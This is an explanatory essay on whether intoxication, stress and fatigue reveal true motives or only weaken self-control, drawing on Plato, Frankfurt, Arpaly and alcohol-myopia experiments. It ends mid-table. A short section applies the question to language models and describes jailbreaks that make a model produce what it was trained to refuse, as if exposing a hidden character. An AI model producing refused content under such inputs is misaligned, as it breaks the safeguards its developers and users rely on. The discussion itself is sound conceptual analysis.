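# Do stress, intoxication and fatigue reveal true motives or only weaken self-control?

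## The belief that pressure shows what a person is really like

Many people believe that drink, exhaustion and danger show what someone is really like. When a person acts out of character under one of these pressures, others have to decide what the behavior means and whether to hold it against them. Psychologists and anthropologists have tested parts of the belief, and philosophers have argued over what "really like" could mean. Some users have recently applied the belief to language models, the AI systems that write text, and think a model's misbehavior under pressure reveals its hidden character.

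### One insult, four explanations

Nobody at Martin's office has heard him say an unkind word. At a leaving party, after about six drinks, he tells his friend Ruth in front of the whole table that she got her promotion by flattering the boss. The next morning his colleagues disagree about what happened.

One colleague thinks that Martin has envied Ruth for months and that good manners kept him quiet until he got drunk. On this *revealing reading*, pressure removes a check on an existing motive and lets it show. A motive here is any want or concern that moves someone to act, whether or not they approve of it. A second colleague doubts that there was any grudge. In this colleague's view, everyone at the table was talking about Ruth's promotion, an easy joke came to mind, and Martin was too drunk to notice her face or remember who else was listening. On this *degrading reading*, pressure impairs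 attention, memory and control, so behavior follows prominent cues or becomes erratic.

Somebody else says that alcohol makes Martin hostile. He became hostile at the sixth glass and was no longer hostile by breakfast. On this *altering reading*, the state itself produces motives that were absent before. The last colleague points out that everyone at that table expects drunk people to be rude and forgives them for it. On the *scripted reading*, people in the state do what they or their group believe it causes or excuses. Martin need not have been pretending, since a person can follow such a script without noticing.

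The revealing and degrading readings are easy to confuse because both start from a loss of self-control, a failure to act on a considered aim when an immediate impulse is stronger. Heath (2015), in *Why do people behave immorally when drunk?*, reports that most current research on alcohol's psychological effects assumes some version of "disinhibition" theory, on which alcohol provokes no specific feeling and merely weakens executive control, the capacity to hold back impulses. If that is right, it counts against the altering reading, at least for alcohol, but it doesn't settle the dispute between the other two. Both colleagues can agree that Martin's restraint failed, but they disagree about whether the impulse behind his insult existed before the party or arose there.

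Saying what someone is like means describing a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. A man may envy one friend over one promotion without being an envious man, so even proof of Martin's grudge would not establish what he is like. Philosophers disagree about the separate question of which of his motives count as his own.

### In vino veritas, and Plato's wine test

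The best-known statement of the belief is the Latin saying *in vino veritas*, "in wine, truth". Live Science's *Are people more honest when they're drunk?* repeats the usual attribution to Pliny the Elder, the Roman officer and encyclopedist of the first century AD, and adds that similar sayings go back to ancient Greece. But Pliny was citing an existing proverb. In a tirade against drunkenness in his *Natural History*, he writes that "truth has come to be proverbially credited to wine" (in the translation on the website Attalus). His examples mostly concern secrets, more than character. Drinkers reveal the provisions of their wills or facts that later lead to their deaths, and a guest's glances show a husband what the guest wants from the wife.

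The phrase "Wine and truth" appears in Athenaeus's *Deipnosophistae*, a Greek collection of table talk from around AD 200. Scholars now trace it to the poet Alcaeus, some eight centuries earlier. Athenaeus also cites the historian Philochorus for the stronger claim that men who drink heavily reveal their disposition. The Babylonian Talmud includes the saying that a man is known by his cup, his purse and his anger.

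An actual argument appears in Plato's *Laws*, translated by R. G. Bury in *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1926). An unnamed Athenian, discussing education with Clinias, a Cretan, and Megillus, a Spartan, pictures a human being as a puppet whose inner cords pull against each other. The cord of calculation is golden and gentle, and it needs helpers to win against the hard cords of passion. The Athenian asks what strong drink does to this puppet. The speakers agree that it intensifies pleasures, pains, passions and lusts, and that a man who has drunk his fill loses his perceptions, memories, opinions and thoughts entirely and returns to the condition of a young child, with very little self-control.

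In Plato's Laws, the Athenian defends drinking parties by imagining a potion that fills even the bravest drinker with terror and wears off after a night's sleep. Any lawgiver would want it as a safe way to test and practice courage. No such potion exists, but wine makes people bold and confident, so it can test the opposite quality, shame. Shame here means the fear of disgrace that holds a person back when everything else encourages them to do as they please. One could discover that a man is savage by doing business with him, or that he is a slave to sexual pleasure by entrusting one's family to him, but the Athenian thinks a drinking party is a cheaper, safer and quicker test.

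Baima's *On the Value of Drunkenness in the Laws* distinguishes two uses of wine in Book I of Plato's *Laws*, as a test of shame and as training in resisting pleasure. It also lists the safeguards Plato adds elsewhere in the work. A wise, sober and elderly leader presides, nobody drinks while on duty, the parties belong to the festival of Dionysus, and only people near forty or older may get drunk. Baima insists that Plato means actual drunkenness, but the Roman author Aulus Gellius, whose summary appears in Sententiae Antiquae's *Drink and Refresh the Weary Mind*, denied that Plato had praised it. Gellius thought Plato was making the milder claim that wine, under good supervision, could safely bring out faults that shame usually conceals.

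On Baima's interpretation, the drinker reveals his true character, but Plato's own account of wine makes that hard to accept as it stands. If wine strengthens lust and drives out thought, then the man who misbehaves at the party has stronger lusts and fewer thoughts than he will have when sober the next day. His behaviour at the party shows how well his shame restrains him under these conditions. A city might well want to know this when choosing its officials, but it does not show what the man wants when sober.

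Plato opens Book II by asking whether discovering people's natures is the only benefit of wine parties, and answers that they also help to preserve education. Drinkers' souls, he writes, become like iron heated in the fire, softer and younger, so that a good legislator can mould them and even turn an insolent character into its opposite. This fits the view that wine alters people far better than the view that it reveals them. If the party can change a guest's character, the host cannot assume that the character he sees at the end was there at the start.

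The Roman poet Lucretius made a similar claim about danger, writing, in a translation hosted by Perseus, that peril tears off the mask and the reality remains. His examples are men who boast that they need no philosophy to face death, but who sacrifice black sheep to the gods of the underworld once they are exiled and disgraced. But exile may have given these men a fear they did not have at home, in which case their boast was sincere when they made it.

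Popular opinion today is also divided. *Personality May Change When You Drink, But Less Than You Think*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the idea that people turn into somebody else when drunk as a popular one. *An Experimental Investigation of Drunk Personality Using Self and Observer Reports* (Winograd, Steinley and colleagues, 2017) notes robust stereotypes in various cultures about how drinking changes personality. In *Staying in the 'sweet spot'*, an interview study of British youth, a non-drinker called Corinne says her friends would not want to meet their own drunk versions, which the researchers take to mean that the friends see the drunk self as the mask. A Twitter user in *Examination of social worlds of risky drinking* wants the law to "punish the person, not the blood alcohol level". Because these beliefs conflict, the popularity of any one of them is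 poor evidence that it is true.

### Four tests that separate the readings

Martin's colleagues could argue all week without settling the question, because each of them can find an explanation that fits a single insult. To tell the explanations apart, someone has to vary the circumstances or bring in information from outside the party.

| Test | Revealing | Degrading | Altering | Scripted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
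| Change the cues | The same motive shows wherever it finds an opening | The act changes with the most prominent cue | The new motive shows across different cues | The act changes with what the group expects or excuses |
| Give a placebo | Little or no effect | Little or no effect | Little or no effect | Much the same act as after real alcohol |
| Measure the person sober or rested | The existing motive predicts the act | The motive predicts little; weak self-control and the cues predict more | The earlier motive predicts little | Beliefs about the state predict the act |
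| Ask afterwards | The person recognizes the motive, perhaps with shame | The person is puzzled, or points to whatever set it off | The person remembers the feeling and finds it foreign | The person cites the state as an excuse |

The first test is to keep Martin equally drunk while changing the conversation at the table. Mocking whoever happens to be the subject of conversation would support the degrading reading, while steering the talk to Ruth's promotion when everyone else is discussing football would support the revealing one. Experiments on alcohol myopia, the theory that alcohol narrows attention to the most prominent cues, use a version of this design. Even an existing grudge needs an occasion, so Martin's silence in a room without Ruth would not favour either reading. A more informative test keeps the occasion for the insult and adds a strong cue for doing something else.

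To separate the effects of alcohol from the effects of believing one has drunk it, experimenters serve a placebo, a drink that people think contains alcohol but doesn't, and watch whether their behavior changes. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which participants recorded an advertising message and then rated their own attractiveness on film. Those who thought they had drunk alcohol gave themselves higher ratings, whether or not they had drunk any. This is an expectancy effect, a change in behavior caused by the belief that one has drunk alcohol rather than by the alcohol itself. A placebo cannot show whether alcohol reveals motives or weakens self-control, since both would require the real drug. Nor does a positive result entirely rule out a hidden motive, because a man who believes he has an excuse may use it to air an old grudge. Danger is even harder to imitate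 with a placebo, because someone who wrongly believes that the building is on fire is under real stress.

The third test requires evidence about Martin from before the party, such as what he wrote about Ruth in private or how he voted on her promotion. The evidence has to be independent of the insult, because colleagues who search their memories afterwards will find signs of envy that they would otherwise have forgotten. It also has to concern his attitude to Ruth, because a sober test of his self-control might predict that he will say something regrettable but not that he will say it to her. In an article that The Next Web (2019) republished, one of the researchers behind a study of drunken moral judgment reports a comparison of this type. People who chose when sober to push someone off a footbridge to save more lives made the same choice when drunk, and those who refused when sober also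 refused when drunk. Choosing in a moral dilemma is quite different from insulting someone at a party, but the same comparison of sober and drunk behavior can be used for both.

Asking Martin afterwards is the easiest test and probably the weakest. He has every reason to disown the remark, and heavy drinking may have erased his memory of it. People can have motives they disapprove of, so regretting the remark doesn't rule out that it revealed a real one. It is more useful to ask whether he recognizes the thought as one he has had before. Even so, his answer is some evidence. Live Science gives the example of a drunk friend who vows to quit a job and takes it back the next morning. It quotes Aaron White of the US National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, who distinguishes the truth from what a person believes is true while intoxicated. According to Herodotus, the Persians made it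 a rule to reconsider when sober whatever they had decided when drunk.

Most experiments of this kind compare groups, and the effect size d puts their results on a common scale. It is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around their average). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In *Would you believe an intoxicated witness?*, viewers gave an average drunkenness rating of 2.20 to a witness who appeared to have been drinking and 1.24 to one who looked sober. The standard deviation was about 0.45 in each group, which makes d 2.14. Few effects on behavior are nearly that large, and in a small sample even a sizable d can be due to chance, so it matters whether other laboratories can replicate it.

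### Why people extend the belief to language models

A language model first goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. It can then continue a sermon as well as a threat. *Post-training* turns this text predictor into an assistant with particular habits and refusals, and the character it shows by default is its *assistant persona*. The model's *context* is all the text it has available when it writes its next words, including the user's messages and its own earlier replies. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets the model to produce what post-training taught it to refuse. People extend the belief about drink to such a system because the model talks about itself in the first person and its two stages of training look like a raw nature with manners on top. A refusal then resembles Martin's politeness, and a jailbreak resembles the sixth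 glass. But the rival readings apply just as easily. A strange input may only disrupt the model's processing, or it may set up a character that was not there before, or the model may be continuing a familiar kind of story about a machine that drops its mask.

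## Which motives count as a person's own

The colleague who thinks that drink exposed the real Martin relies on two premises. The first is that Martin envied Ruth before the party, and the second is that the envy is more truly his than the restraint that hid it. People who argue about drunken remarks usually argue about the first premise. Once it is established, they tend to accept the conclusion without arguing for the second.

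Neither age nor concealment makes a motive more a person's own. Suppose Ruth finds a year of messages in which Martin complains to his brother about her promotion. The messages prove that his envy is old. But during the same year he congratulated her, covered for her when she was ill and kept his complaints from her, so his restraint is just as old. The fact that he hid the envy doesn't make it more his own either, since people hide passing irritations as well as their deepest wishes.

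### What a lapse can measure

A small model shows how much an observer can learn from the insult. Let I be the pull of an impulse and R the strength of the restraint against it. A person acts on the impulse when I is greater than k × R, where k is the share of the restraint that is working. Suppose k is 1 in a sober person and 0.4 after six drinks. The numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter.

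| Person | I | R | Sober (k = 1) | After six drinks (k = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin | 3 | 5 | 3 is below 5: silent | 3 is above 2: insults Ruth |
| Tom | 1 | 5 | 1 is below 5: silent | 1 is below 2: silent |
| Clara | 1 | 2 | 1 is below 2: silent | 1 is above 0.8: insults Ruth |

Martin and Tom have the same restraint and have drunk the same amount, but only Martin says something offensive, so his lapse shows a difference in their motives. If drinking lowers someone's restraint from 5 to 2, and they keep quiet when sober but speak when drunk, their pull must be above 2 and no higher than 5. To this extent, the view that intoxication reveals motives is right.

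Clara's case weakens the inference. Her grudge is as slight as Tom's, but she has so little restraint that after six drinks she insults Ruth just as Martin does. Unless someone has measured restraint separately, the lapse shows only that the pull is between 0.4 and 1 times the restraint. The model also assumes that alcohol doesn't change the pull, I. If alcohol had raised Tom's pull from 1 to 3, he would have behaved exactly like Martin, even though his grudge was slight before he drank. Using a single k is also a simplification, because alcohol may weaken a restraint more when the drinker doesn't notice the cue that supports it.

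Even if we could measure all three numbers perfectly, we still wouldn't know which motive is more truly Martin's. His restraint of 5 might consist of 4 points of affection for Ruth and 1 point of fear of a scene, while another man's might consist of 1 point of affection and 4 points of fear for his job. Both men have a pull of 3, and both blurt out the same insult after the same number of drinks. The other man may seem to have revealed feelings he had been hiding. But Martin likes Ruth more than he envies her, and on this model he liked her just as much while he was insulting her. The alcohol only reduced how much that affection influenced what he said.

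Kindness can slip out in the same way. At the same party Helen, a manager who believes that praise makes trainees lazy, tells a nervous trainee called Sam that he is the best she has ever had. A rule that the impulse is always the real person makes Martin cruel and Helen kind, while a rule that the restraint always is makes him kind and her cold. Neither rule looks right for both cases, and philosophers have tried to say what else could make a motive someone's own.

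### Wanting, approving and valuing

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A person has what he calls a second-order volition when he wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt describes an addict who hates his craving and always fights it in vain. Both the craving and the wish to abstain are literally the addict's own desires, but he wants the wish to abstain to win. Frankfurt holds that by wanting this, the addict makes that wish "more truly his own" and withdraws himself from the craving. A second addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires wins. A third, the willing addict, is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded.

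Martin could resemble any of these men. If he is ashamed of his envy and wants not to act on it, the insult went against what he wants, much as taking the drug does for the unwilling addict. If he enjoys his resentment and wishes he had the nerve to voice it, the insult is fully his. If he has never given the envy a thought, neither the envy nor the silence is more his own than the other. How easily the words came out doesn't settle which man he resembles, because Frankfurt allows that some people who want to be kind are moved by nastiness without forethought or struggle. This account reflects badly on Helen, because she wants her principle to govern how she treats trainees and so has withdrawn herself from the impulse behind her kindness to Sam.

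Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why a desire about a desire should have any special authority, since it only adds another desire to the conflict. A person might not care which of his second-order desires wins, and the same could happen at every higher level. Frankfurt had anticipated this regress and answered that a decisive commitment ends it, which Watson finds arbitrary. Drinking makes the problem practical. At the sixth glass Martin may be pleased with his own spite and want it to move him, and the next morning he may want the opposite. Both are second-order volitions, so being second-order doesn't settle which one counts as his own.

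Watson bases his own proposal on the difference between desiring something and thinking it good. A squash player who is losing badly may have an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see nothing good about injuring him. Watson defines people's values as the principles and ends that they would put forward, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as making up a good and defensible life. Martin's envy may be like the squash player's urge, except that it has lasted a year. Or he may think that somebody ought to object when flattery wins promotions, though not at a party and not at Ruth's expense. In that case he values part of what he said, but his desire to say it was out of proportion to how much he values it.

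Watson says that a desire, or the condition in which it arises, can affect what someone judges to be good for as long as it lasts, and he gives the effects of drugs and alcohol as examples. So if Martin was convinced at the sixth glass that Ruth deserved it, that conviction need not be among his values. Watson also recognizes that the motives that restrain someone may not be their own. Someone who grew up believing that divorce is always wrong may keep recoiling from it long after they have stopped seeing any reason to. If Martin's manners or Helen's principle about praise persist in the same way, they are no more the person's own than a craving is.

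Calm reflection may not always give the right answer either. In *Self-expression*, Sripada (2015) points out that a man with a puritan upbringing might go on judging sex sinful even when completely sober and calm. He adds that perhaps only raw lust would make the man realize where he stands. This is the best support any of these philosophers offers for the popular belief, but it is limited. Passion might help someone notice a concern he already has, but he would still need some other reason to think that the concern is his own and that the passion didn't produce it.

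### Impulses that are better than the person's judgment

Helen's case resembles one that Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, takes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy in a slaveholding society, has helped his friend Jim to escape from slavery. He believes that this is stealing and resolves to turn Jim in, but he cannot bring himself to do it when the opportunity comes. He concludes that he is weak-willed and bad. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett attributes Huck's failure to a soft heart. Arpaly thinks Huck can't betray Jim because he has come to perceive Jim as a person like himself, though he has not consciously drawn that conclusion. If she is right about his motive, Huck deserves praise for acting against his considered judgment.

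So the impulse can be the better and deeper part of a person, but that doesn't mean drink brings the deeper part out. The Nazi minister Joseph Goebbels suffered attacks of compassion for the regime's victims, which he blamed on fatigue and stress. Arpaly imagines him letting a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany because he is tired. She argues that he would deserve hardly any credit, because his racism ran deep and he normally overcame his compassion with ease. She contrasts him with Huck, who "does not need fatigue or alcohol to help Jim".

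In the threshold model, Huck's pull exceeds his restraint even at k = 1, while Goebbels's compassion affects what he does only when k falls. This nearly reverses the popular belief, since a motive that shows only when someone is drunk is weaker than whatever opposes it when they are sober. But a motive can be weaker than its opponent and still be strong. A shy man with a pull of 30 and a restraint of 50 will say nothing until he is drunk, but he may be deeply in love. Arpaly suggests other signs of how deep a concern goes, including what people feel, what they notice and how much it takes to stop them acting on it. If Helen notices on ordinary working days that Sam is struggling, and feels bad after scolding him, then her praise at the party probably came from a real concern for him. If she never thinks about him, the praise was closer to a whim.

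An act can be better evidence of a strong motive when the person's condition makes it harder. Arpaly describes a person who keeps helping others while severely depressed, and a teacher who comes to class despite a bad migraine. Their concern must have been strong to overcome these conditions. Six drinks made Martin's insult easier, so it is weaker evidence of a strong motive. The same reasoning explains why people excuse minor wrongs committed under stress, since being uncharitable takes much less indifference when one is grieving than when one is cheerful.

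An insult needn't express hostility. Arpaly imagines Jeanne, who is rude to Joseph because she wants to vent the tensions of a long day by saying whatever comes to mind. She is to blame, since the likelihood of hurting him should have stopped her, but she bears him no ill will. She would be more to blame if she enjoyed hurting people. Martin may also have been venting, in which case his remark showed too little concern for Ruth's feelings but no hidden grudge.

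### Conflicting cares in one person

It may also be a mistake to choose between envy and restraint in Martin's case. Sripada thinks a person's deep self consists of everything they care about, and that these cares can conflict. In his sense, caring about something means wanting it for its own sake, wanting to go on caring about it, being inclined to judge it good and having emotions that depend on how it fares. Someone offered a pill to erase a care would feel at least some loss at the prospect, but might not mind losing an ordinary desire. People can be mistaken about what they care about, and they can care about bad things.

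Sripada gives the example of Jeeves, who nearly always obeys his disagreeable boss without complaint. When the boss insults him once too often, Jeeves angrily tells him to back off. The outburst is statistically out of character, but it may well express his care for a minimum of respect, even though he also cares about pleasing people in authority. An action expresses the self if even one care supports it, whatever the others favor. If Jeeves had exploded in a blind rage that no care supported, the outburst would have been alien to him.

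For an action to express a care, the care has to favor the action, not just help cause it. Sripada imagines a father who worries so much about his missing son that he gets a headache and takes an aspirin. His love for his son caused him to take the aspirin, but taking it doesn't express that love. Similarly, Martin might have drunk six glasses because he was grieving for his mother. His grief would then help explain the insult, but the insult would express nothing about his mother.

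On this account, the insult expresses who Martin is if he cares about outdoing his colleagues, and so does his year of silence if he cares about Ruth. This supports the claim that the envy is his, but not that it is *more truly* his, as the popular belief requires. Likewise, Helen's strictness and warmth as a manager can both be her own.

Sripada lets a person's priorities matter, which makes some cases hard to classify. A dieter who gives in to temptation expresses a flaw of her own, such as self-indulgence. The unwilling addict doesn't express himself by taking the drug, even if he cares about pleasure, because his health and relationships matter far more to him. Yet the dieter may also put her health first. McConnell objects in *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?* that the account wrongly holds real addicts who are struggling to recover morally responsible for their relapses.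 Martin is similarly hard to classify if he cares a little about status and a great deal about Ruth.

Ruth may mainly want to know whether she is entitled to be angry, and she might not need a theory of Martin's deep self to answer that. In *Responsibility and the shallow self*, Reis-Dennis (2017) argues that anger and resentment can be justified even when an action reveals nothing significant about the person's deep self, cares or quality of will. If he is right, Ruth can justifiably resent the insult without having learned what Martin is like.

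### Whom observers call the real person

These philosophers often appeal to people's intuitions about cases, and psychologists have studied those intuitions. In a typical experiment, one group reads about a person whose behavior changes from bad to good, and another reads about a change from good to bad. Both groups say whether the new behavior shows the person's true self emerging. Participants are more likely to say it does when the change is for the better. A general belief that later behavior is more authentic cannot explain this difference, because both groups are judging the later behavior.

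In *Value Judgments and the True Self*, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that observers were more likely to see the true self in behavior they considered morally good than in behavior they considered bad. They replicated the effect and showed that observers' own moral values influenced their answers. A religious man who is attracted to other men but believes that he must not act on it has an impulse and a restraint, just as Martin does. Given this finding, observers who approve of gay relationships should tend to see his true self in the attraction, and those who disapprove should tend to see it in the belief.

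Morality also affects judgments of how much someone has changed. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) describe experiments by Strohminger and Nichols in which adults imagined that another person's traits had altered. Participants thought that changes in moral traits, such as empathy or criminality, would change the person more than changes in personality traits, such as shyness. Strohminger and Nichols also found that friends and relatives of people with diseases such as Alzheimer's were most likely to say that the patient's identity had changed when they perceived a change in moral character. These studies measure whether someone seems to be the same person, not which of two conflicting motives is the true one.

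People's moral judgments also affect how they describe a lapse. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) links beliefs about the true self to judgments of what a person values, whether he has shown weakness of will and whether he deserves praise or blame. Two observers could therefore agree on everything Helen did and still disagree about whether she lost control of herself or showed her true self.

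Strohminger, Knobe and Newman reviewed this research in *The True Self* (2017). One contributor to Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, an online discussion of the review, thinks the evidence shows that people in different cultures share the notion of a moral true self. Some participants suspected that self-flattery explains this notion. The reply was that people are just as selective when they judge others, so self-flattery is an unlikely explanation.

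The finding raises a problem for Sripada, who says that his picture of a self with bad parts matches common sense. He quotes the historian Thomas DeFrank, who recalled Gerald Ford describing Richard Nixon as 90 percent a good person whose bad side sometimes overwhelmed the rest. The surveys suggest that many people tend to leave the bad parts out of the true self. But this is only a tendency, and someone can be readier to credit the true self with good behavior while still admitting that it has flaws. Perhaps ordinary people also use "true self" to mean something like a person's best self. If so, they aren't mistaken about motives when they leave the flaws out, because they are answering a different question from the one about Martin.

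In either case, people's judgments of who someone really is partly reflect their own values. Suppose that observers judged entirely by their own values, and that 80 of Helen's 100 colleagues admired warmth. Then 80 would say that her warmth when drunk revealed the real Helen. If only 30 admired warmth, 30 would say so, although Helen's motives would be the same. Real observers are less extreme, but their agreement that a drunken kindness shows a good heart is still weak evidence that it does, because many of them would have agreed whatever the motive.

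Drunken insults are different because, if the survey results carry over to drink, most people should be reluctant to see the true Martin in them. In that case, a preference for good true selves cannot explain why some people do. Those people may simply mean that Martin was already envious before he drank.

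## Alcohol experiments that change what the drinker notices

In several experiments, drinkers were more careful or less aggressive than sober people. The threshold example cannot explain these results, because six drinks cut Martin's restraint to 40 percent of its strength and did not change his envy, so drinking could only make him less restrained. According to the theory that predicted the results, a drinker loses track of whatever is less noticeable, which is sometimes the reason for holding back and sometimes the temptation.

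### How alcohol myopia works

The psychologists Steele and Josephs published the theory, called alcohol myopia, in 1990. *Alcohol and Violence in the Emergency Room* gives their definition, a "state of shortsightedness" in which the immediate and superficially understood parts of an experience influence behavior and emotion too much. *Alcohol, Self-Regulation and Partner Physical Aggression* (2018) traces the idea to Taylor and Leonard's earlier proposal about aggression and calls alcohol myopia the predominant model of intoxicated behavior.

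According to the theory, alcohol reduces how much information a person can take in and think about at one time. The remaining attention goes to whatever stands out most, and weaker or more distant cues get little or none. People often lose sight of their reasons for holding back, because those reasons tend to be distant. A hangover is hours away, and a promise to a partner takes some effort to call to mind, while an insult or an attractive stranger is right there. This is why drunkenness often looks like the release of impulses. But under the theory, drinkers follow whichever cue is most prominent, and that cue can also be a warning.

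By narrowing attention, alcohol should change Martin's behavior a great deal only under inhibition conflict, when strong cues favor an act and other strong cues oppose it. Drunk or sober, he passes the salt when asked, because he has no reason not to, and he doesn't set fire to the restaurant, because nothing tempts him to. In a conflict, the two sides moderate each other while he is sober, so he congratulates Ruth a little coolly. If he is drunk and notices only one side, he goes to an extreme.

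### The 1985 meta-analysis

In *Alcohol and social behavior I*, Steele and Southwick (1985) tested the claim about conflict with a meta-analysis, which combined the results of 34 studies comparing drinkers with sober people on 12 kinds of social behavior. They rated each published test as high or low in inhibition conflict and checked their ratings against those of independent judges. Drinkers behaved about 0.1 standard deviations more extremely than sober participants in low-conflict tests, but one standard deviation more extremely in high-conflict tests. If scores follow a bell curve, the average drinker was more extreme than about 54 percent of sober participants in a low-conflict test and about 84 percent in a high-conflict test.

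The effect of conflict grew with the dose of alcohol. It held for nearly all the behaviors, and participants' beliefs about alcohol's effects did not explain it.

The ratings are the weak point of the method. Nobody assigned experiments at random to high or low conflict, so the high-conflict ones may also differ in other ways, for example by involving stronger emotions or using more sensitive measures. Agreement between judges shows that people can apply the definition consistently, but not that the participants felt torn. Raters who know an experiment's result may also be more likely to see conflict where alcohol had an effect. Such biases could inflate the tenfold difference, though they would have to be large to produce all of it.

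A more basic problem is that this pattern cannot settle the dispute about Martin, because the revealing reading predicts it too. In the threshold example, too, drink changes the behavior only of people who have both an impulse and a restraint. So anyone who thinks alcohol exposes suppressed motives should also expect its effects to be largest under conflict. To tell the two readings apart, experimenters have to keep the conflict and change which side of it the drinker notices.

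### Drinkers who become more careful

*Alcohol Myopia and Condom Use* (MacDonald, Fong and colleagues, 2000) reports four studies that varied the cues people saw and measured their intentions to have sex without a condom. Drinkers reported riskier intentions than sober people when the situation contained cues that encouraged sex. With subtle reminders of the danger, the two groups were equally cautious, and with strong reminders the drinkers were more cautious. If alcohol simply disinhibited people, drinkers should have reported riskier intentions whatever the cues.

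Salon's *Safety in a glass?* (2000) describes one of the studies, in which bar patrons had their hands stamped with "AIDS Kills", "Safe Sex" or a happy face, and researchers measured their breath alcohol. MacDonald told a newspaper that whether alcohol makes drinkers risky and impulsive "depends on the situation", though most people believe that it does. These studies measured intentions, however, and a man who intends to use a condom while he is looking at a warning may behave differently later that night. The bar patrons also chose how much to drink, so the drunker ones may have differed from the others before they started drinking.

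In the first experiment of *Alcohol Intake Can Reduce Gambling Behavior* (Wagner, Sevincer and colleagues, 2018), 120 German students gambled on a computerized slot machine after drinking vodka and tonic or tonic alone. The researchers told all of them that they were getting alcohol, and sprayed the placebo glasses with vodka to make this believable. Blood alcohol in the alcohol group averaged 0.064 percent. Each student had 5 euros to gamble at 10 cents a spin, and could stop at any time and keep the rest. One version of the machine displayed "Chance of winning 1/100" in large letters and the 100-euro jackpot in small ones, while the other reversed the sizes. The researchers had fixed the sequence of wins and losses, so nobody won the jackpot.

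The participants in a second experiment had gambled in the past three months. In a third, members of the public made 25 choices between a risky lottery ticket and a safer one with the same expected value.

| Average per person | Odds large, placebo | Odds large, alcohol | Odds small, placebo | Odds small, alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spins, students | 43.5 | 26.2 | 43.5 | 37.5 |
| Spins, recent gamblers | 43.4 | 29.2 | 39.5 | 44.3 |
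| Risky tickets, general public | 13.9 | 9.1 | 15.7 | 12.6 |

Drinkers gambled less than sober people in all three experiments when the odds were in large letters, with effect sizes d between 0.68 and 0.86. The results for recent gamblers fit the theory best. Drinkers in that group took about 14 fewer spins than sober gamblers when the odds were prominent and about 5 more when they were not. The lottery results fit less well, because alcohol reduced risky choices by almost 5 with large letters and by about 3 with small ones, so the size of the letters made little difference to alcohol's effect. Wagner and colleagues compare the drinkers who saw prominent odds with each of the other groups, and report the direct test of whether alcohol's effect depended on the lettering only in a supplement.

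A jackpot in large letters did not make the students who drank gamble more than the sober ones, though the theory might also seem to predict that it would. The researchers argue that people expect to see a big prize on a slot machine, so even a large one doesn't stand out. A pilot study in which 51 people rated the displays gave this some independent support. Still, the gambling experiments are much better evidence that a prominent warning restrains drinkers than that a prominent temptation makes them gamble more.

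The researchers then took the slot machine to a music club and tested 119 patrons, whose blood alcohol ranged from zero to 0.18 percent. When the odds were prominent, people who had drunk more played fewer spins. There was no such relation when the odds were in small lettering. Results from the two versions differed reliably once blood alcohol reached only 0.031 percent.

In the threshold example, if alcohol only weakens restraint, it cannot make a drinker more careful than a sober person. Someone who thinks alcohol reveals true motives could reply that the careful drinkers were revealing their caution. That may be true, but it makes the view much less interesting. If the size of the lettering decides whether a man reveals his greed or his prudence, his behavior at the machine is little evidence of which is stronger in him.

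Drunken resolutions seem to depend on cues too. In *Alcohol Breeds Empty Goal Commitments*, Sevincer and Oettingen (2009) asked participants to name their most important interpersonal goal and estimate their chances of reaching it, then gave them alcohol or a placebo. The drinkers felt strongly committed regardless of their chances. But Wagner and colleagues describe two later studies in which drawing attention to low chances made drinkers less committed to unattainable goals than sober people were. So a drunk friend who swears he will win back his ex-wife may sincerely want her back, but how firmly he swears it may depend on whether someone has just reminded him how unlikely that is.

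### Distraction and aggression

Another way to test the theory is to occupy drinkers' attention with something unrelated to the conflict, rather than with a warning that gives them a reason to stop. Giancola and Corman (2007), in *Alcohol and Aggression*, had men compete against a fictitious opponent in a game where the players gave each other mild electric shocks. They measured each man's aggression by the strength of the shocks he chose. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The End of Barroom Brawls*, the participants were young men in Kentucky, and the drinkers had three or four screwdrivers (vodka and orange juice). Some of the men also had to do a memory task during the game.

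Drinkers with nothing to distract them were aggressive, but those doing the memory task gave milder shocks than men in the placebo group. According to the Association for Psychological Science, sober men had enough attention for both the task and the provocation, so they stayed somewhat aggressive, while the task left the drinkers with little attention for the shocks they were receiving.

If alcohol had merely removed the men's restraint, remembering a sequence shouldn't have restored it. A hard task could even have made them more aggressive by using up what self-control they had left. In a second study, Giancola and Corman varied the difficulty of the task and found that keeping four items in order reduced aggression best, while easier and harder tasks did not work. An easy task may leave room for noticing the provocation, but the theory does not so readily explain why a harder one should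 fail. Perhaps the men gave up on it or found it annoying.

Other laboratories have had mixed results. In a 1992 experiment with 64 college men, distracted drinkers instead appeared to be the most aggressive group. In *Does distraction reduce the alcohol–aggression relation?* (2011), Gallagher and Parrott tested 159 men aged 21 to 35, who received both shocks and a verbal insult from a fictitious opponent. Distraction again lowered the aggression of the men who had been drinking.

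The opponent was invented for the experiment, so none of these men had a history with him. Their anger began in the laboratory, a few minutes before they acted on it. The experiments show that drunken aggression doesn't require an old grudge, and that a person can lose interest in retaliating once something else holds his attention. They didn't test how a drinker behaves toward a colleague he has resented for a year.

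### The same man after the same six drinks

The threshold example can include these findings if each motive is weighted by how noticeable its cue is. Suppose Martin's envy still has a strength of 3 and his restraint 5, and, for simplicity, that all of his restraint is affection for Ruth. When he is sober, he notices everything, so both weights are 1. After six drinks, a motive's weight stays at 1 if its cue stands out and falls to 0.4 if it doesn't. He insults Ruth if his weighted envy is greater than his weighted affection, and proposes a toast to her if his weighted affection is greater by more than 3. As before, the numbers are invented.

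| Situation | Envy | Affection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 5 = 5 | Says nothing |
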